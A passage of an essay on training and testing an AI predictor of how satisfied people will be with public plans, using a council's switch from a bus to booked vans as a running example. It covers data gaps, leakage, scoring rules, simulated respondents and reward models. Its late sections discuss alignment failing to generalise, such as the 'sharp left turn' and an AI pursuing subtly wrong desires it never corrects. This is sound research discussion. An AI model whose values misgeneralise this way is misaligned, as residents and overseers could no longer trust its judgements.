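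The dataset has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people, but only 1,194 conditions. The number of conditions matters more because a satisfaction predictor has to generalise across plans. Reading a paragraph and answering a question is also very different from living with vans for a year. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, which has more responses (25.9 million, from 208,021 people) but a similar limitation, because it consists of sessions in behavioural experiments.

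Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 field experiments, which change something in people's ordinary lives, from the economics literature. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, built a set closer to Dearnaley's idea by pairing plans that economists had registered in advance with the results they later published. Vivalt used language models to write 14,103 forecasting questions from the plans of 39 studies, without showing them the results. Vivalt could match 5,307 of these questions to a number in the finished papers and put 3,171 of those on a common scale. After further checks, mainly that each question and its result concerned the same thing, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

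About nine in ten questions dropped out, even though these researchers had said beforehand what they would measure. Council memos are vaguer, so an even larger share would probably drop out. The economists also chose outcomes that interested them, such as whether a visitor to an online shop buys anything, and only some of these are very informative about satisfaction.

One archive also records the results of the losing options. The news site Upworthy showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses 128,217 rows of these tests. In one pair, 1.20 per cent of readers clicked a headline whose writer agrees with a woman's claim that a superhero has a mental illness, and 0.27 per cent clicked an alternative about why nobody calls Batman crazy. Clicks don't measure satisfaction,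 since people click on articles they then dislike. But a council archive with a measured result for every option would be very valuable.

### A complete record for the vans

Here is what one training record might look like if the council chose the vans. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Contents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ratings | 200 bus passengers give the service a mean of 6.0 out of 10 | September 2023 |
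| Plan | Six vans that residents book by phone, with two operators; the bus carries 400 passengers a day | Memo of 4 March 2024 |
| Alternatives | Keep the bus; vans plus a bus at school times; vans with five operators | Same memo |
| Decision | The council votes for vans with two operators | 12 March 2024 |
| Start | The vans replace the bus | 2 September 2024 |
| Immediate rating | Mean of 7.1 at the end of booking calls | September 2024 |
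| Serious harm | A dialysis patient can't get through, misses treatment and ends up in hospital | November 2024 |
| Outside event | The county raises fares on all public transport | January 2025 |
| Hindsight rating | Mean of 5.6; four in five average 6.5 and one in five average 2.0 | September 2025 |
| Comparison town, which kept its bus | Mean falls from 6.2 to 5.5 | September 2023 and September 2025 |
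| Label | The spread of hindsight ratings; an estimated effect of +0.3; one case of serious harm | September 2025 |

The model reads the plan, the alternatives and the earlier ratings from both towns, then predicts the label. Its input must exclude everything from after the vote, including the fare rise. The memo must be the version councillors saw, because a later correction about the number of operators would reveal the problem.

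The 2025 survey should go to people who used the bus before the change, wherever they are now, because a questionnaire handed out in the vans would miss everyone who gave up on the service and bought a car. The three rejected options have no results, so their labels stay blank.

### Plans that nobody tried

Blank labels do damage mainly because councils choose the plans they expect to work, rather than choosing at random. Suppose 100 towns consider vans. The 30 that already have a good call centre go ahead, and residents are pleased in 24 of them. In the other 70, vans would have pleased residents in only 21. A model trained on the towns that tried vans will estimate an 80 per cent chance of success, while the figure for all 100 towns is 45 per cent. The training data include no towns without a good call centre, so an agent could recommend vans everywhere and disappoint residents in many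 towns.

The model can learn that the call centres matter only if the memos mention them and a few towns without one also tried vans. A ministry that pays for thirty van schemes could instead choose the towns by lottery from those that apply. The records would then show how well vans work in typical applicant towns, including some that would have been too cautious to go first.

Rejected drafts don't fill the gap, because nobody found out how they would have turned out. If a designer noted that the team dropped a feature because customers would hate it, the note is only a colleague's forecast. Bankrupt companies' archives are slanted toward failure, the opposite of council records. Registered experiments are selective too. Vivalt points out that the studies with the most detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

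### Other reasons for a change in satisfaction

In the training record, satisfaction fell from 6.0 to 5.6 after the vans arrived, which looks like a verdict against them. But the county also raised fares, and ratings in the town that kept its bus fell even further. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimate of what the vans did:

$$(5.6-6.0)-(5.5-6.2)=-0.4+0.7=+0.3$$

The estimate assumes that ratings in both towns would have moved in parallel if neither had changed its service. If each of the four surveys has 200 separate respondents, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.28 and a 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.85, so even this careful record can't show whether the vans helped. A model would need many such records to learn anything, and assigning towns at random would make each record more trustworthy.

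The same problem arises with headlines, because a fascinating story attracts clicks whatever its title. In one of their methods, Jung and An dealt with this by giving each article $i$ its own appeal, $\alpha_i$, and each headline $h$ a score, $\ell(h)$. The predicted share of readers who click is

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i+\ell(h))}}$$

For the two superhero headlines, the observed click rates imply scores that differ by 1.5, regardless of how popular the story was. A satisfaction predictor could give each town a baseline in the same way, so that a plan doesn't score higher just because it was tried in a town where people were already satisfied. Randomisation can also fail. Jung and An discarded more than six months of Upworthy's tests because of a known imbalance between the groups of readers.

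A model can also predict outcomes well without learning how a plan affects them. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) examined two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Models tuned on pilot data predicted individual decisions only in Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccination. People who distrust vaccines are unlikely to get one with or without encouragement, so a model can predict their decisions well without learning the effect of encouragement. A satisfaction predictor could likewise learn which towns have residents who complain about everything, yet be useless for choosing between a bus and vans in any town.

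### Results that the model has already read

If a local newspaper printed the van survey in October 2025, a language model trained on later text may repeat the result from its training data instead of predicting it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a stated knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on papers first released after that date, which left 21 papers and 862 questions. Vivalt also searched conference talks, seminar abstracts and press reports for earlier hints of the results, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models flagged none in the papers Vivalt kept, but flagged some in papers it had excluded because the search found such hints.

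*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of those studies compared the models' predictions for novel scenarios with human predictions.

Jung and An, like Campos and colleagues, reserve their most recent cases for testing. This keeps later cases out of the fine-tuning data, but the model's pretraining data may already include them. Upworthy's headlines, which date from 2013 to 2015, are old enough to have been included. Giving the model a search engine makes the problem worse because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns, pages from after the chosen date get past the date filter.

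Researchers often check for memorisation by testing whether a model is more accurate on events before its cutoff than on events after it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tried this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The models still failed the check, even though none of them could have read the answers. One possible explanation is that a model's knowledge goes stale, so its forecasts get worse as events move further from the cutoff. The check can therefore wrongly suggest memorisation, and it can't replace test cases that are really new.

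New cases for hindsight ratings take a long time to arrive, because the plan itself must start after the model's training cutoff. If only the survey came after the cutoff, the training text might include months of residents' complaints. If the vans must start after April 2026 and run for a year, the first fair test of a model with GPT-6 Astra's cutoff would be in May 2027, and its makers may well have replaced it by then. Researchers can avoid the wait by training their own model on text that ends in, say, 2020, and testing it on plans that started later. That model would be weaker than the best commercial ones, so its score would be weak evidence of how well they predict.

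### Disasters

Suppose one van scheme in 2,000 leads to a death. A dataset of 5,000 schemes, more than four times the number of conditions in SocSci210, would contain 2.5 such schemes on average and would have an 8 per cent chance of containing none. A model trained on it could score very well by always predicting that nobody dies.

Developers could add 200 cases from accident investigations. About 4 per cent of the records would then involve deaths, nearly 80 times the true rate, so developers would have to correct the model's probabilities afterwards. Investigators also write with the outcome in mind, and pick out warning signs that looked trivial at the time. Developers should therefore put the original memo in the record and use the investigator's summary only for the label.

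Near misses are more common than disasters and may show how one could happen. The town could count every call from a dialysis patient that nobody answered, including those where a neighbour drove the patient to hospital in time. These counts would help a model recognise a dangerous phone desk. Developers could not tell from them how often an unanswered call ends in a death, so they need another way to bound that chance.

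### What simulated outcomes can add

Filling the many gaps in the data with labels from a language model could teach the predictor to imitate that model, including its mistakes. The model could play the residents, much as Liang and colleagues had one play shoppers, but its answers about an untried van scheme would only be another model's forecast.

These mistakes can do more damage than an accuracy score suggests. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which model-generated labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet a regression using them produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. This can happen when errors correlate with a variable being analysed. If a simulator overrates phone booking mainly for older people, its average may look fine even though its comparison of old and young people is wrong. Hullman and colleagues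 also report that simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones and to exaggerate the effects of experiments.

Simulation is safer when researchers combine it with real answers. Suppose the vans have run for a year, and a model simulates ratings for 2,000 residents with a mean of 6.4. The council also surveys 100 residents. Their real mean is 5.7, while the model's mean for the same 100 people is 6.3. The model is 0.6 too high where the council can check it, so the corrected estimate is 5.8. In general, with real ratings $Y_i$ from $n$ people and simulated ratings $\hat f$ for those people and for $N$ others,

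$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(\tilde X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-\hat f(X_i)\right)$$

where $X_i$ and $\tilde X_j$ are what the model knows about each person. If both groups are random samples of the same residents, the second term removes the model's average bias.

The gain depends on how well the model predicts each person's answer. If answers have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 100 real answers has a standard error of 0.20. Adding the model's predictions lowers this to about 0.12 if their errors have a standard deviation of 1.2, but only to 0.19 if it is 1.9. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) develops a method with the same aim for randomised trials. In the vaccination trials, *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* found gains in precision of up to 15 per cent in Sweden and none in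 Ghana. An ordinary logistic regression on the same attitude questions did about as well.

The correction needs residents who have lived with the vans, so it can make a survey cheaper but can't replace the trial. Before a trial, simulated residents can still help find confusing survey questions and suggest which version of the plan to try first. If they complain mostly about waiting on the phone, the council might compare two operators with five first and test the colour of the vans later.

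## Training the predictor and measuring its accuracy

Once developers have records of plans and their results, they can train a language model to pick the better of two plans, to predict the ratings people will give, or to reason in writing and then state a probability. The best method depends mostly on how the record keepers measured satisfaction.

### Training on pairs and on ratings

Developers can train the predictor on pairs of schemes when their records come from different surveys. One county might ask passengers for a mark from 1 to 5, while another asks whether the service has got better or worse. Developers can't pool these answers, but they can see which of two schemes in the same county did better. They then train the predictor as they would a reward model, using the Bradley–Terry formula, but the winner of each pair is the scheme with the better measured result rather than the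 one a rater preferred.

A scheme can also score higher by chance. Suppose the true average ratings of two schemes differ by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and each scheme is rated in a separate survey of 200 passengers whose answers have a standard deviation of 2. The worse scheme will then score higher in about 16 per cent of such pairs.

When every survey uses the same question and scale, the model can predict the rating itself, and what it learns to predict depends on how training penalizes errors. Of the 400 passengers, 320 would rate the vans 6.5 and 80 would rate them 2. If the penalty is the square of the error, the model learns to predict the mean, 5.6, which is a rating none of them would give. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, it learns to predict the median, 6.5, which doesn't reflect the 80 low ratings.

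A model that gives a probability to every possible mark can represent both groups. As in reward-model training, its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each passenger's answer. If a passenger answers 2, the penalty is 1.61 for a model that gave that answer a 20 per cent chance and 3.91 for one that gave it 2 per cent. This penalty ignores how close a miss was, so when the answer is 7, probability placed on 6 is treated the same as probability placed on 1. The ranked probability score takes closeness into account by comparing the forecast with the answer at each step of the scale.

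Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned language models on individual answers from SocSci210, their archive of 210 experiments. Fine-tuning brought the predicted spread of answers closer to the real one on studies the model had never seen. The improvement was 26 per cent in one version of the paper and 36 per cent in another. This shows that a model can learn something general from past experiments, but it is weak evidence of how good the final predictions were.

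### Reasoning before giving a probability

Some forecasts need arithmetic, which a model has little chance to do if it must produce a rating at once. The van plan, for example, fails because the town has two phone operators and needs five. Developers can let the model write out its reasoning before it gives the probability of a definite event, such as passengers' mean satisfaction being higher a year after the change than before it.

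Nobody has to write the reasoning for the training data. The model makes several attempts at each plan, a scoring rule rewards each attempt once the result is known, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring kinds of reasoning more likely. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

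$$B=(p-o)^2$$

Lower is better. A model that gives the vans a 70 per cent chance of raising satisfaction scores 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. If 70 per cent is the true chance, its average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A model that exaggerates and answers 90 per cent averages 0.25, the same as one that always answers 50 per cent. More generally, if the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

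$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so the model does best by forecasting the true chance. A reward for being on the right side of 50 per cent wouldn't encourage this, because forecasts of 70 and 90 per cent would earn the same.

The Brier score barely penalizes a model for underestimating the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose the true chance of a death is 1 in 2,000 and a model puts it at 1 in 100,000. Its expected Brier score is only about 0.05 per cent worse than a correct model's, a difference that would be too small to notice among the other errors in training. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected loss is about 34 per cent worse. Developers who want the predictor to answer Dearnaley's question about very bad outcomes should therefore use the logarithmic penalty for that question, or train on it separately.

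Outcomes are also a noisy reward. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a careless forecast of 20 per cent will score better than a careful forecast of 70 per cent three times in ten. Training therefore needs many settled questions before good reasoning reliably earns more reward. Prediction markets have supplied such questions for other subjects. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model, rewarding it according to what happened, and it forecast about as well as OpenAI's much larger o1. Town plans have no comparable supply, although one van scheme could provide several questions, about waiting times, missed appointments and passenger numbers as well as satisfaction.

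Language models have become good general forecasters. In 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better). Someone who always gave a 68 per cent chance to the outcome that occurred would score about the same. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, scored 0.081. In another comparison, from the summer of 2026, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. These comparisons were about events in the news, and people's reactions to a plan might be easier or harder to predict.

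### How well models predict experiments

Most of the evidence about human reactions comes from social science, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with results they already have. In the main study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary participant and the text that one group had read, then asked how that person would answer. They averaged the simulated answers for each group and took the difference between two groups as the predicted effect.

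The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. In an earlier version of *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, with 476 effects, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85, which means that a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about in training, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment on emotions and gender had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

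The *Nature* team also tried 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments side by side. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that a megastudy's treatments resemble each other. Ranking twenty moving stories by how many minds they will change is harder than predicting that a moving story will change more minds than a dry footnote. The council's decision is closer to ranking the stories, since its options are mostly variants of one van scheme.

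GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately than their order. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study, pointed out that it estimated them at around twice their real size. Bickley also noted that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, as would be expected if people and models make partly different mistakes. If the errors of each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated, the errors of their average have a standard deviation of about 0.35. A council could ask its transport officers for a forecast before showing them the predictor's, so that it doesn't influence theirs.

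Hullman and colleagues describe a broader replication by Cui and colleagues (2025), in which language models took part in 156 published studies. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If 100 plans would make a difference and another 100 would not, a model with those rates would predict an effect for 81 of the first group and 83 of the second, so its predictions would not help distinguish them. These figures are upper limits across several models, and some of the effects that were not significant in people were probably real but too small for the original samples to detect. Even so, a test set made up only of plans that worked would not reveal any false positives.

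Predicting the results of field experiments is closer to what a satisfaction predictor has to do. Chen and colleagues reached 78 per cent accuracy on the 276 field experiments they had collected. This figure would be more informative if compared with a simple baseline. If, say, 70 per cent of published experiments find what their designers expected, a program that always picks the expected result would be right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about people.

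The model's accuracy was also uneven. Chen and colleagues found that the results either formed two clusters or leaned heavily to one side, and they traced the weaker results to experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which seems to describe a larger version of the same work with 319 experiments, reports that accuracy was also lower for studies of gender and for non-Western settings. An agent that relied on the average of 78 per cent would trust its predictions too much on the questions where mistakes cause the most resentment, such as whether a change to the buses treats some residents unfairly.

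People also form opinions of a plan by talking to each other. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o simulating the participants. In one, participants read about an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In another, they judged whether a harmful military incident was deliberate. In the third, they judged a proposal that came either from their own side or from an adversary. The simulated participants decided alone, talked it over as equals, or advised a leader who then decided.

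The simulated and human data led to the same classification of the effect in all three individual experiments. In groups, the direction of the effect matched in five of six comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least five matches about 11 per cent of the time, so the group result is only suggestive by itself. It is also a weak test of group behaviour. Discussion did not significantly weaken the effects seen in individuals in the original human experiments, so a model that ignored the discussion and repeated its individual answers could have done well. The human results were published in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so they may have been in the model's training data.

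### Ranking plans and judging whether any is worth doing

Correlation measures how consistently predictions and results rise and fall together, and it stays the same if every prediction is doubled or raised by a point. But these errors matter to an agent deciding whether to act. Suppose the council thinks vans are worth their cost only if they raise satisfaction by at least half a point. A predictor that doubles every effect will predict a gain of 0.8 when the true gain is 0.4, and the council will buy vans that aren't worth their cost.

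A constant bias is worse because it can make a harmful plan look beneficial. Imagine another town whose residents are fond of their bus. The table gives invented figures for how much each plan would change their mean satisfaction compared with keeping the bus.

| Plan | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Three vans, one operator | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Six vans, two operators | −0.1 | −0.6 |
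| Six vans, five operators | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Six vans, two operators, bus at school times | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Six vans, five operators, bus at school times | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The predictor ranks all five plans correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the real changes in residents' satisfaction. Yet every plan makes residents less satisfied, and the predictor recommends three of them. An agent that chose the top-ranked plan would do less damage than with any of the other four, but leaving the bus running would have been better.

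Halving the predictions would correct an exaggeration like the one in the *Nature* study, but it wouldn't help here, since half of +1.0 is still positive. If the town knew the real changes, it could fit a straight line to them:

$$\text{real change}\approx-0.59+0.49\times\text{predicted change}$$

The line turns the prediction of +1.0 into −0.10 and brings the other predictions close to the truth. Developers can estimate such a line from plans that other towns have carried out and use it to correct new forecasts. They need plans of all qualities, including disappointing ones, and the correction holds only while new plans resemble the old ones. Reports of a predictor's accuracy should therefore give the slope and constant of this line along with the correlation.

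*Automated Social Science* suggests another way to get more accurate numerical predictions. It used language models as both the scientists and the subjects in simulated social situations, including an auction. When asked directly, a model predicted the signs of the effects well but could not reliably predict their sizes, even though the people were simulated. Its predictions were much better when it could use a causal model the system had fitted to the simulated data. A satisfaction predictor might likewise do better if given an estimate, based on earlier schemes, of how many points passengers' ratings drop for each extra minute on the phone.

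### Simulating residents one by one

A council could estimate how many residents would end up at the bottom of the scale by simulating each resident and counting the answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested this on 340 Americans who had answered two questions about vaccines in a 2022 survey. Three widely used models predicted each person's answers from six facts about them, including age, education and political party.

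Of the real respondents, 70 per cent agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4 per cent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, and its predictions had about a quarter of the variance of the real answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 per cent would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash got the average nearly right, but it too almost never predicted the neutral answer. An ordinary statistical model given the same six facts matched individuals' answers more closely than the language model did in four of the six combinations of language model and question.

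When profiles don't fully predict people's ratings, a model that must give one rating per person can't both minimize its squared error and match the spread of real ratings. In the van example, a fifth of the passengers would rate the vans 2 and the rest 6.5. If nothing in their profiles shows who belongs to which group, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 5.6 for everyone, which has no spread. A simulator could match the real spread by assigning 2 to a random fifth of the passengers and 6.5 to the rest, but its average squared error would double from 3.24 to 6.48.

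This makes it easy to improve a simulator by one measure and spoil it by another. Huang and Lee measured agreement with weighted kappa, which can be written in terms of the means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ of the predictions and the observed answers:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2+\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2+(\mu_{\text{pred}}-\mu_{\text{obs}})^2}$$

Suppose real answers have a variance of 1, predictions have the same mean and a variance of 0.25, and the correlation between the two is 0.4. The mean squared error is then 0.85 and kappa is 0.32. If the variance of the predictions rises to 1 and the correlation stays the same, the error grows to 1.20 but kappa rises to 0.40, so a developer who tracked only kappa would think the predictions had improved.

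Huang and Lee moved political party to different places in the profile and rewrote a casual prompt as a formal survey record. Kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but squared error also rose in eight of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal prompts raised kappa on a question about federal oversight of vaccine safety but made the predicted distribution of answers less accurate. The other two models did not show this pattern, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works well with one model will suit another.

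A model that gives a probability for each answer a person might choose can predict individuals well and still produce a realistic spread of answers across a group. In September and October 2026, several companies began offering "decision models" that output these probabilities directly, without writing any text. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested fourteen of them on a 68-question survey of Lithuanian employees about work. Averaged over 100 people, the probabilities were much closer to the real distribution of answers than the same models' forecasts rounded to a single answer per person. Rounding discards the probabilities of less likely answers, and a council needs those most when 80 passengers would be unhappy with its plan.

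However, all fourteen models were worse at predicting a particular person's answers than a forecast based only on how often other respondents gave each answer. The employees' profiles were part of the problem. Even a regression fitted to real people's profiles and answers improved on those frequencies by only 1 per cent, so knowing someone's age, job and education helps very little in predicting their answers. The models were also worse than most text-writing models at reproducing which answers go together, which would matter if the council wanted to know whether the people who can't manage the phone line also have no other way to travel.

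Newer models may not solve these problems. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive models in ten product lines, scoring how closely each simulated sample resembled the real one. In five lines the newest model was clearly worse than an earlier one, and in none was it clearly better. The score is rough, since a second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that general progress in AI automatically produces better simulated respondents.

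Richer profiles help more. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations that Park and colleagues built from long interviews with about 1,000 people. They were 85 per cent as accurate at reproducing a person's survey answers as the person was when answering again two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation would have matched 68 per cent. But a newer study, reported by Gupta (2026) in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, found that such "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. For the vans, a town could interview the dialysis patients and others who depend most on the bus, and use cheaper group-level forecasts for everyone else.

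Simulated people may also behave more rationally than real people. Hullman and colleagues note that in decision tasks, language models frequently fit theories of rational choice better than humans do. A simulated passenger might book tomorrow's van tonight, when the phone line is free. If real passengers all phone at eight in the morning, the simulation won't show the busy line that makes the plan fail.

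### Survey answers and lived results

Most survey experiments collect near-immediate ratings, so a model can predict their results well and still favour plans that merely sound good. Field experiments measure what people do over a longer time, but a model's 78 per cent accuracy at picking the result doesn't show how satisfied people were. Researchers have also tested models on reported life satisfaction, which concerns a person's whole life rather than a particular plan. Very few have tested whether a model can forecast how people would rate a plan after living with it.

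In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the statistician and computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) questions whether simulated survey-takers measure anything. He separates forecasts of countable events, such as the number of votes for a candidate, from estimates of "a fuzzy psychological aggregate", such as the share of people who would vote for that candidate today. Recht sees nothing wrong with modelling the count without talking to anyone. A hindsight rating is hard to place because it belongs to both groups, since it lies in the future but is also an answer that depends on how the council words the question.

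Developers can check a predicted rating more easily if the predictor also forecasts results they can count. Suppose it predicts a mean rating of 6.4 and one unanswered call in twenty, but the actual rating is 5.6. If one call in three went unanswered, the predictor was wrong about the phone line, and developers need better data about phone lines. If only one in twenty did, it underestimated how much people dislike booking by phone, and developers need to interview more passengers.

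A test on real schemes should also compare the predictor with a simple baseline that forecasts no change, because an error that looks small can still be larger than the baseline's. Suppose a predictor's forecasts of mean satisfaction for 100 van schemes are wrong by an average of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If mean satisfaction in those towns moved by only 0.5 points on average, up or down, the council would have been more accurate if it had assumed that residents would feel the same as before.

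## Applying the predictor to unfamiliar subjects, peoples and times

A council that found the predictor useful for its vans would soon ask about other plans, such as closing a library or providing an AI companion that phones housebound residents every evening. Councils in other countries would want to use it too, and everyone would keep using it as attitudes changed. These cases would differ from the training records, which AI researchers call distribution shift, and such differences often make a trained model less accurate. Developers could collect new records first, but that takes more than a year for each kind of plan, and no records exist for a plan that nobody has tried. Dearnaley wanted the predictor for those untried plans, so the proposal depends on its predictions being accurate for them too.

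### Reasons to expect the skill to carry over

The predictor would start with everything its language model has picked up from human writing, so van schemes would not be its only source of information about people. A model trained on thousands of complaints about hold music doesn't need van records to predict that people hate waiting on the phone. Fine-tuning may only have to train it to use this information when it is given a plan. If so, records about vans could also improve forecasts about libraries. Two results are consistent with this explanation. Kolluri and colleagues' model improved on experiments that weren't in its training data, and Liang and colleagues reported that their hindsight-trained assistants also improved on other benchmarks.

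The AI researcher Beren Millidge went further in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so judgement should hold up better in new situations. Millidge gave five arguments:

- Reward models are often just a small layer on top of a large language model, and they work well without much training effort.
- A judge that is unsure can assume the worst and will generally do fine, while an agent that is unsure still has to find something that works.
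- Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the same seems to be true of many other problems.
- People rarely get into trouble by mistaking bad situations for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't bring it about.
- Young children know what they like, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

These arguments work best for outcomes that somebody has already described. Almost anyone can see that it is bad for a dialysis patient to be stranded at home. But the van memo mentions only six vans and two operators, so the predictor has to work out that a patient could be stranded. A person checking a proof has every step on the page, whereas a person checking a plan must first predict its effects, which takes much of the skill needed to make a plan. Millidge's arguments therefore give good reason to think that the predictor will recognise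 a bad result it has foreseen, but less reason to think that it will foresee the result.

A predictor that assumes the worst by giving every unfamiliar plan a low score can't help the council choose among those plans. This approach also requires the predictor to detect that a plan is unfamiliar.

### Reasons to expect it to fail

Training data settles a judgement only where it contains examples, as Soares's case of the smiling people illustrated. Suppose every harmful plan in the van records injured somebody, drew complaints and lowered the hindsight rating. A predictor could take "harm" to mean any one of these and fit the records equally well. Now the council proposes the AI companion. It injures nobody and draws no complaints, and a year later residents rate it 9 out of 10. But their neighbours have stopped visiting because they assume the residents already have company. Signs of harm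 that always occurred together in the van records no longer do, and those records can't show which of them mattered.

In one of Armstrong's examples of this problem, an AI could conclude from its training either that it should make people happy or that people want more videos of happy people. The second conclusion fits the training better. Armstrong thinks the AI would be safer if it considered that its makers may have meant the first, and pursued both goals.

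In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong argued that values are harder to extend to new situations than facts. Researchers can test a model of the world against observations and drop concepts that stop being useful. But no experiment can show whether an AI has extended "harm" correctly, and nobody wants an AI to drop "human" from its values because the concept has become inconvenient. Armstrong thinks that people can correct an AI case by case, but that an aligned AI will eventually need to recognise unfamiliar cases itself and find the concepts that matter. Armstrong has not shared all the details of the plan for building such an AI.

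The essay illustrates the difficulty with an old story, in which Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes to have replied by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Claude Fable 5 the story, but described the chicken only as a small, pale, stupid fellow whom Diogenes was holding by the neck. Claude answered that the fellow was clearly human and recommended using a chicken instead.

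This was one informal trial, and a commenter objected that Claude had only a few words to work from, while Plato's audience could see the bird. But a satisfaction predictor would also have only the council's words. A memo that calls people who can't manage the phone line "customers who have yet to adopt the service" makes them hard to recognize in much the same way.

Soares expects the problem to get worse as AI improves. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) argues that capabilities generalise better than alignment, so an AI might suddenly become competent far outside its training without its good behaviour carrying over. Soares called this the "sharp left turn". A podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), connects it to changing concepts. A more capable AI has a better model of the world, and a goal its makers defined in terms of the old model may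 go badly wrong in the new one.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, suggests why capabilities might generalise better than alignment. Suppose training gives a model the false hunch that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When code that relies on such an answer fails to run, the model has a reason to find and correct the mistake. Slightly wrong desires don't cause a similar failure that would alert the model, because it judges its desires by the desires it already has.

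That argument is mainly about what an AI wants. The same essay suggests that AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want is not the main obstacle, which is encouraging for a predictor that only has to judge plans. Whether an agent would act on the judgement is a separate problem. Anyone can also check a forecast of ratings by comparing the predicted 5.6 for the vans with the residents' actual rating a year later, so researchers can measure whether the forecasts carry over. Armstrong's objection still applies to the choice of ratings as the target, because the council could be making a mistake even if a predictor correctly forecast a 9 for the AI companion.

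### Tests of reward models on unfamiliar data

Much of the relevant evidence comes from reward models, which score answers instead of plans. One of the largest studies, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), took pairs of answers to the same question on internet forums and trained models to pick the one with more votes.

The researchers first trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave the best results on outside tests, and using only its mathematics board made surprisingly little difference. When predicting which answers ordinary chatbot users preferred, the model trained on mathematics was right 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for the model trained on the whole site. Judging answers seems to involve some skills that carry over from one subject to another.

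The team then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs and measured their average penalty on twelve sets of test questions. The penalty was the same kind used in ordinary reward-model training.

| Kind of test | What the model had to do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot well-written answers that were off the subject or contained errors | The penalty fell steadily for models of every size |
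| Objective | Pick correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding | The penalty fell consistently for the largest model, but the smallest did not improve on any test |
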